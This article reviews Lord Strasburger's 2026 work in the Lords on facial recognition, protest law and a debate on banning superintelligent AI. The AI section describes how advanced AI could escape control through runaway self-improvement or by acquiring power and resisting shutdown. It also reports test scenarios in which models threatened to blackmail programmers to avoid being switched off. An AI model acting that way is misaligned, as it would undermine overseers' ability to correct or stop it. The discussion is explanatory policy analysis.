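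Doocey's Amendment 374 was a Liberal Democrat attempt to limit the use of facial recognition at protests. UK Parliament's *Fourth Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2026) gives three other sponsors. Strasburger was not among them, but he spoke for the amendment on 9 March 2026, calling the technology "a mass surveillance tool that can scan every face in a crowd", according to Parallel Parliament. He argued that some people would stay at home if attending a demonstration meant having their faces scanned. He wanted Parliament to decide who draws up watchlists, what happens to the images and who investigates mistakes.

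The amendment covered less than the speeches supporting it did. Before imposing conditions on a march or assembly under the Public Order Act 1986, a senior officer would have had to confirm that live facial recognition would not be in use, unless both Houses had approved a code of practice. The amendment did not cover protests on which the police imposed no conditions, so officers could have continued to scan crowds there.

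Current evidence suggests that live facial recognition is more accurate than Strasburger implied when he told peers that a protester might suffer because "an algorithm made a guess". The Metropolitan Police, the heaviest user, reported that it scanned about three million faces in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts were for black people, which is too small a sample to establish a rate but is a reason to keep checking for racial bias. Results are much worse for retrospective searches, in which officers compare a stored image with a database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used to search the national police database and found, at one setting, false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

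The two uses became confused in the debate. Doocey described an innocent South Asian man whom police arrested in Southampton and held for nearly ten hours over a burglary 100 miles away. Software had wrongly matched him to CCTV footage, so this was a retrospective search, which amendment 374 would not have affected. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones cited research in which up to 38% of young Londoners said they would avoid protests or public events where police were using the cameras, though fewer may stay away in practice.

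Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer and leading barrister, made a better argument for a code. Human rights law requires any interference with privacy to be "prescribed by law", and he doubted that leaving the matter to each force's discretion would meet that test. Hanson agreed that the police needed a new legal framework. He said that a ten-week consultation had ended in February, that the government would respond by the summer, and that Parliament should not pre-empt the result. When a peer asked whether the proposals would also cover shops, he would not say.

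Doocey withdrew the amendment without a vote, so the Act contains no such limit. She did not sound reassured about deletion. According to a transcript of the debate by Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site, she recalled visiting London's police stations as a member of the Metropolitan Police Authority and finding that almost 60% had not followed the rules on storing and destroying samples. By July 2026 the government had put £11 million into 40 new live facial recognition units and was still working on the framework, according to a minister in Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism*. Strasburger had warned in March that limits would be much harder to set after the technology had spread.

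### Driving-licence photographs

Clause 154 of the bill, originally clause 138, widened the purposes for which the police could get automatic access to Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) records, which include photographs of more than 50 million drivers. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on Crime and Policing Bill for Committee Stage* (2025) warned that the clause would put most Britons in "a digital police line-up" without their consent.

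Strasburger added his name to amendment 396, which would have banned facial recognition searches of drivers' photographs. According to TheyWorkForYou, he said in Committee in January 2026 that the database should not serve "a purpose for which it was never intended", though he accepted that facial recognition could be a useful tool. The ban came back at Report stage as amendment 380. Its supporters pointed out that people have to supply a photograph in order to drive, so they had no real choice.

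Hanson replied that police did not run facial recognition searches on the database and that the clause only updated the law. Doocey answered that the previous government had openly justified an almost identical clause as a way to allow such searches. Baroness Fox of Buckley, a non-affiliated peer, added that police chiefs had told a Commons committee they wanted access for this purpose (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

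Hanson also claimed that the amendment would stop an officer from checking a driver's identity at the roadside, but its single sentence prohibited only "biometric searches using facial recognition technology". An officer could still have looked up the driver's name and compared the photograph by eye.

Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, raised a more serious objection. He gave the hypothetical example of a serial rapist who could be identified only through the DVLA database. A match would start an investigation, and nobody would be charged on that evidence alone. A total ban would have prevented the search, and the objection is hard to answer if one considers only that case. A law allowing such searches for the gravest crimes, with a judge's approval, would have met much of the concern on both sides, but the House did not have that option before it.

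Pannick thought peers should wait for the detailed regulations, which both Houses would have to approve. A supporter of the amendment replied that the Lords virtually never rejects regulations. The amendment lost by 123 votes to 40, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. Strasburger voted for it, along with 37 other Liberal Democrats, Fox and one Conservative. The defeat left the question of face searches to regulations and the government's consultation.

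### Covering your face at a protest

Strasburger's own amendment, 369A, concerned a new offence of concealing one's identity at a protest. Under clause 133, originally clause 118, the police could designate an area where they expected a protest to involve crime, and anyone who hid their face there could go to prison for up to a month. The accused had a defence if they could prove they had covered their face for health, religion or work.

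Police could already order people in a designated area to remove a mask. But according to the government's factsheet on public order offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), someone could obey, walk somewhere else and put the mask back on, a loophole the government wanted to close.

Strasburger objected that many law-abiding people had other reasons for hiding their faces. He mentioned opponents of hostile foreign governments who feared for their families, critics of their own religious communities, and survivors of domestic abuse. In Committee he also complained that people could commit the offence without knowing they were in a designated area. When Hanson said that Lord Macdonald of River Glaven was reviewing protest law and would consider such points, Strasburger asked whether peers should "knowingly pass faulty legislation" and leave Macdonald to sort it out.

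His amendment replaced the three defences with one of "reasonable excuse", as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had recommended. Pannick signed it, and much of the debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, was about his example of an Iranian who wants to demonstrate against the regime and has relatives in Iran. Hanson said that the police would only designate an area if they suspected crime, so a largely peaceful protest outside an embassy would not qualify. But the police could designate an area because of other people's crimes, and the Iranian would still be inside it. Pannick added that the government had already accepted health, religion and work as good reasons in those areas. Hanson did not explain why fear for one's family was a worse reason, except to say that the three defences were easy for officers to understand.

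Ease of use matters to the police. Hogan-Howe said that everyone in a crowd would have an excuse and that officers could not judge them all on the spot. When a peer suggested that the courts could decide later, Hogan-Howe pointed out that the person would already be in a cell by then. He declined to give an opinion on the Iranian.

The amendment also had a drafting weakness. According to its explanatory note, it would put the burden of proof on the police, but its text required the accused "to show" a reasonable excuse and did not specify who had to prove what after that. The bill dealt with this properly elsewhere. Under section 160 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a protester caught with a flare can raise a reasonable excuse, and the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum penalty is a fine. The Act therefore treats a protester with a flare more leniently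 than one with a scarf over their face, which is difficult to justify.

Strasburger forced a vote on 9 March and lost by 172 to 88 (UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). His side included 56 Liberal Democrats and 23 crossbenchers, a much broader group than the one that supported the DVLA amendment later that day. No Conservative voted, although the party's front bench had spoken against the amendment. Labour peers cast 152 of the votes against it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the campaign group Liberty, had urged ministers to accept it but did not vote.

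The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 as section 157, with only the original three defences. It applies only if the police have taken all reasonable steps to tell the public about the designation. This partly addresses Strasburger's point about ignorance, but someone who missed the announcement can still commit the offence. A designation lasts up to 24 hours, and a superintendent can extend it once for another 24.

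His case against the bill's restrictions near places of worship was weaker. He warned that Parliament Square and Trafalgar Square, which both have churches nearby, "could become off limits". The clause let officers impose conditions on a protest near a place of worship, not prohibit it, and only if the protest might intimidate people of reasonable firmness and so deter them from worshipping there. He and Marks wanted to confine the power to protests directed at, or connected with, the place of worship or its worshippers, but the Act does not include that change. The Act also requires officers to consider the cumulative disruption from repeated protests in the same area. Strasburger had called this requirement a "protest allowance" that one group could use up before its opponents could protest.

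### Travellers' phones

On 15 January 2026 Strasburger told the Lords he was "absolutely astonished" that an officer could seize and search a traveller's devices without suspecting the traveller of anything. He said he had learned this only ten minutes earlier. He asked a minister to justify the power and to explain how an officer would choose one passenger over another.

The power already existed under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, which lets officers at ports and airports question travellers, without prior suspicion, to find out whether they are involved in terrorism, and examine what they are carrying. The bill extended the power to information that a device can access online. His surprise is odd, because he had followed the Snowden affair closely. In August 2013 police used Schedule 7 at Heathrow to hold David Miranda, the partner of one of the journalists who had published Snowden's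 documents, for almost nine hours, and took his devices.

His second question was still a good one. The official answer is that officers choose people using general information about threats, such as known travel routes, and must not rely on ethnicity or religion alone. The government argues that requiring suspicion would let through terrorists the authorities do not yet know about. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that an earlier version of the power had breached the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards, but it did not hold that every such search needs suspicion. Strasburger had no amendment of his own on the subject.

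### Palestine Action and other causes

In July 2025 Parliament used terrorism law to ban Palestine Action, a direct-action group that had damaged military aircraft. Strasburger told the Lords that the government had misused that law to suppress demonstrations, and that police had arrested 2,700 mostly elderly people "who were protesting about what was happening in Gaza". Pannick interrupted to say that police had arrested them for supporting a banned group, not for their views on Gaza. Hogan-Howe thought it unfair to blame officers for enforcing a law Parliament had passed.

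Strasburger then complained about the procedure. Ministers had put Palestine Action into a single order with two other organisations, so Parliament could not reject one ban without rejecting all three, which he called "a bit of a fix". Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have required a separate order for each group. In September 2025 Strasburger had also asked about an assessment by government analysts, disclosed in court, which reportedly found that Palestine Action did not advocate violence against people. That finding would not have settled whether the ban was lawful, because the legal definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property.

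He has also raised the difficulties British musicians have had touring the EU since Brexit, and he belongs to parliamentary groups on long Covid and ticket touting. In early 2026 he repeatedly asked when ministers would publish the Equality and Human Rights Commission's code of practice on single-sex spaces, which had to take account of a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. He also asked what organisations should do in the meantime, and whether the government thought there was any doubt about who could lawfully use women's facilities.

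## The 2026 call for a moratorium on superintelligent AI

On 29 January 2026, Strasburger spoke in a Lords debate in which the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI. Peers had discussed the control of advanced AI three weeks earlier, when Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, raised a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

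Hunt's debate was a Question for Short Debate, which ends with a minister's reply and no vote. Speakers had an advisory limit of four minutes, and a government whip interrupted the speaker before Strasburger to remind everyone of it. Strasburger spoke by video link. This appears to be his only speech on superintelligence, as his contributions from April and June 2026 in Westminster Brief's *Lord Strasburger [V]* are about the Supreme Court's ruling on the meaning of "sex".

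### The speech

He defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI "far superior to the best human brains". He said many of the claimed benefits of AI would prove real, but he focused on the dangers and raised many of them (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The first was that a small group controlling ASI could use it to gather economic and political power, leaving most people obsolete and with no say. The second was surveillance. States, companies or the ASI itself could "lock in a highly repressive global regime for generations", for example with live facial recognition, which he was trying to restrict in the Crime and Policing Bill that month. He did not explain why such a regime would last. The usual argument is that dictators have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and that AI could do their work.

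He then warned that ASI might design advanced weapons, speed up an arms race or set off a large conflict, even a nuclear one, by accident or on purpose. With superhuman hacking skills, it could seize power grids, financial systems and communications, perhaps permanently. It could also make lethal pathogens easier to design, which would help terrorists with little training, or use the threat of a pathogen as leverage.

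Some of these dangers come from people who control an obedient AI, and others from an AI that nobody controls. Strasburger discussed both without distinguishing them, but the difference matters for policy. Research that makes AI reliably obedient would do nothing about the first danger on his list, and might make it worse by securing the small group's power. A moratorium would address both kinds of danger, which is a better argument for one than any he gave.

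His account of misalignment was faulty. He said that misaligned systems were those "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer match the interests of humanity, which describes tampering or drift in a system that started out with good goals. Researchers worry at least as much that a system may never have had the intended goals. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than by writing in its goals directly, and the model can learn to produce that behaviour in training while acquiring some other goal. Security against tampering would not help with such a model.

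He described two routes to loss of control. One is the "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. In this scenario, an AI system improves its own algorithms and designs better successors, which do the same, until progress is too fast for anyone to intervene. Whether this would happen depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and a shortage of chips or the time experiments take could slow it down.

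The other route is power-seeking, in which an ASI learns that resources, influence and protection from being shut down help it achieve its long-term goals, and so acquires them. This argument holds despite his poor definition of misalignment because it applies to almost any goal, since a system that is switched off usually cannot achieve it. The Bishop of Hereford, who also spoke, mentioned AI systems that had threatened to blackmail their programmers to avoid being switched off. He called them early examples of "super AI", but they were ordinary models in fictional scenarios that testers had designed to put them under pressure. The tests are evidence that models can behave this way, but provide little evidence of how often they would do so in normal use.

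Strasburger concluded that a moratorium and binding international regulation were "frankly, our only hope", though he said they would be hard to agree on and even harder to enforce.

### The evidence he gave

Strasburger told the House that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, a majority gave at least a 10% chance that ASI could cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is close to the truth, but it depends on the question. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (about 17%) replied. The survey asked them to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. A quarter of respondents put it at zero, while 48%,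 just short of a majority, put it at 10% or more.

AI Impacts also asked smaller, randomly chosen groups directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause it, and 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would. Only the second result supports Strasburger's claim, since a median of 10% means that at least half the group answered 10% or more. The two results are also inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI and so cannot be the more probable of the two. AI Impacts thought the cause might be chance, because different people answered each question, or the tendency to find a more specific story more believable. Either explanation is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures. None of the questions mentioned superintelligence.

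The group surveyed 2,778 people in a larger study in 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Strasburger's "a majority" fits only the highest result, and he could have said "around half" with little risk of contradiction.

He then said that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe, but he named none of them, and the range has no obvious single source. It resembles the results of the 2023 survey, where the medians for the extinction questions were 5% or 10% and the averages ran from about 14% to 19%. Other exercises have produced lower numbers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction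 by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%.

Strasburger argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. That is true by a wide margin in aviation, where aircraft designers have to show that a catastrophic system failure is likely less than about once in a billion flight hours. But engineers base their figures on testing and past failures, while the AI figures are opinions about something that has never happened. I think the comparison still helps him in a way he did not mention, because an aviation regulator would not certify an aircraft whose makers could only guess at the risk.

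Lord Strasburger wrongly described Elon Musk as a "long-standing opponent of regulation" who had come round to issuing warnings. Musk has opposed plenty of regulation, but in 2017 he asked American state governors for AI regulation, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems.

Strasburger ended by quoting Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prizewinner often called a godfather of AI: "It's a good time to be 76". Strasburger gave no date or source. Hinton was 76 from December 2023 to December 2024 and 78 by the time of the debate, so if the quotation is accurate, the remark was at least a year old. It is a joke about not living to see the consequences of AI and isn't evidence of how likely they are, but it fits Hinton's views. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and in December 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity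 within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

### Whether a moratorium could work

Hardly anyone in the debate disputed that superintelligence would be dangerous. Lord Markham, who spoke for the Conservatives and opposed a one-sided moratorium, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%. Peers disagreed about whether countries would agree to stop and whether anyone could enforce such an agreement.

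Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and would probably obstruct others. In the meantime, she wanted Britain to act on its own by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were doing and companies to report on and audit their use of AI. Her plan was more practical than Strasburger's, but it would not stop anyone abroad from building ASI.

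Hunt had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that governments had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, added the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He claimed that every country had signed it within two years, but although it came into force in 1989, not every country had ratified it until 2009. The protocol is also a limited precedent for ASI, because manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals with others, whereas a country that gave up ASI would be giving up something it might think decisive in war.

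The companies have a similar problem. Hunt reported that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Such an offer commits a company to little while nobody else accepts it, but it supports Strasburger's preference for binding rules, since a company that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals.

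Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He preferred a commission on the ethics of ASI and a consultation on regulating the less capable general systems that would come first. The consultation would consider whether to give the institute legal powers to make companies open their models for testing, which they were already doing voluntarily. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, also believed that moratoriums would not work. He pointed to medical research that AI had made possible, such as predicting the structure of proteins, and wanted measured regulation in co-operation with countries that had already started regulating, such as South Korea and Australia.

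Markham made the most detailed case against a moratorium. He said that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can see, and that superintelligent AI would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He worried about the West building it, but more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first while a "one-sided moratorium" restrained the West.

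Hunt and Strasburger had both asked for an international moratorium, not a one-sided one. Markham was also too quick to dismiss the physical obstacles. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which a handful of companies make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Al-Qaeda has neither. But his point becomes stronger as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power, and a treaty that some countries secretly broke would be one-sided in practice.

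Strasburger could have answered some of this. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used for AI training and put large collections of chips under international monitoring. Strasburger conceded that enforcement would be the hardest part but proposed no method. The omission is a pity, given that he had spent years objecting to bulk data collection. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is targeted surveillance, which he accepts, but if dangerous systems could one day run on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban might mean monitoring everyone's computer.

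He also left open how long the moratorium would last. Clement-Jones, who supported the cause at greater length, had joined an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Hinton and others had signed a similar statement in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The bishop wanted a moratorium until machines had something like wisdom and love, and people could shut them down safely. These conditions are vague, but they at least define when the ban would end.

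Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government. She said that existing regulators would continue to deal with most AI systems at the point of use and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She also described Britain's part in several international bodies and £15 million of funding for alignment research. She would not speculate about legislation and gave no direct answer on a moratorium. She closed by arguing that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and using AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, interpreted this argument as a dismissal of a moratorium.

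Clement-Jones had already made the main objection to that approach, which is that a regulator cannot control how people use a system that is cleverer than the regulator and that nobody controls. Regulation at the point of use also comes too late if the danger arises during development, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Lloyd did not address this. But leading in AI gives a government some knowledge of what the companies are building, and the institute's testing depends on their co-operation.

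### ControlAI's campaign

Hunt and another supporter of a moratorium, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, thanked ControlAI, a non-profit group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The group says in *ControlAI's Work in the UK* that it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office since November 2024. These briefings seem to have recruited most of its supporters in Parliament. Its British subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes only about five to ten signatures to them.

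Strasburger did not mention the group in his speech, and in May 2026 he was not among the supporters listed under ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The list included Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford, as well as several people who had opposed him over surveillance: Lord McNally, who defended secret courts, Earl Howe, who took the Investigatory Powers Bill through the Lords, and Baroness Browning, whose amendment he helped to defeat in committee. His absence is probably weak evidence about his views, since the statement calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is less than he had sought in January.

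By July more than 125 lawmakers had backed the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. ControlAI had also worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a cyber security bill amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Strasburger's definition had been based on a system's intelligence rather than the harm it could do. A ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built the system, and neither definition would be easy to apply that early.

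Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of ASI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that ControlAI had drafted the bill, and that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. It is unclear whether Strasburger signed. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

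### From January to December 2026

Ministers had been cautious for most of the year. Five days after Hunt's debate, Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July a minister answering a question about AI legislation offered a bill on "regulation for growth", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

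On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected and might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Such self-improvement was the first of the two routes Strasburger had described in January. The AI Security Institute warned the same day that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

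Burnham still proposed guardrails rather than a moratorium. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposal that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" with four of them. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. A company could build superintelligence under these rules if it could show that people would remain in control. On the institute's own evidence, nobody can show that yet, so a strict reading of the first guardrail would come close to what Strasburger wanted. The announcement does not specify who would interpret the guardrail or what would happen to a company that failed to meet it.

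In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). At the same time, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).
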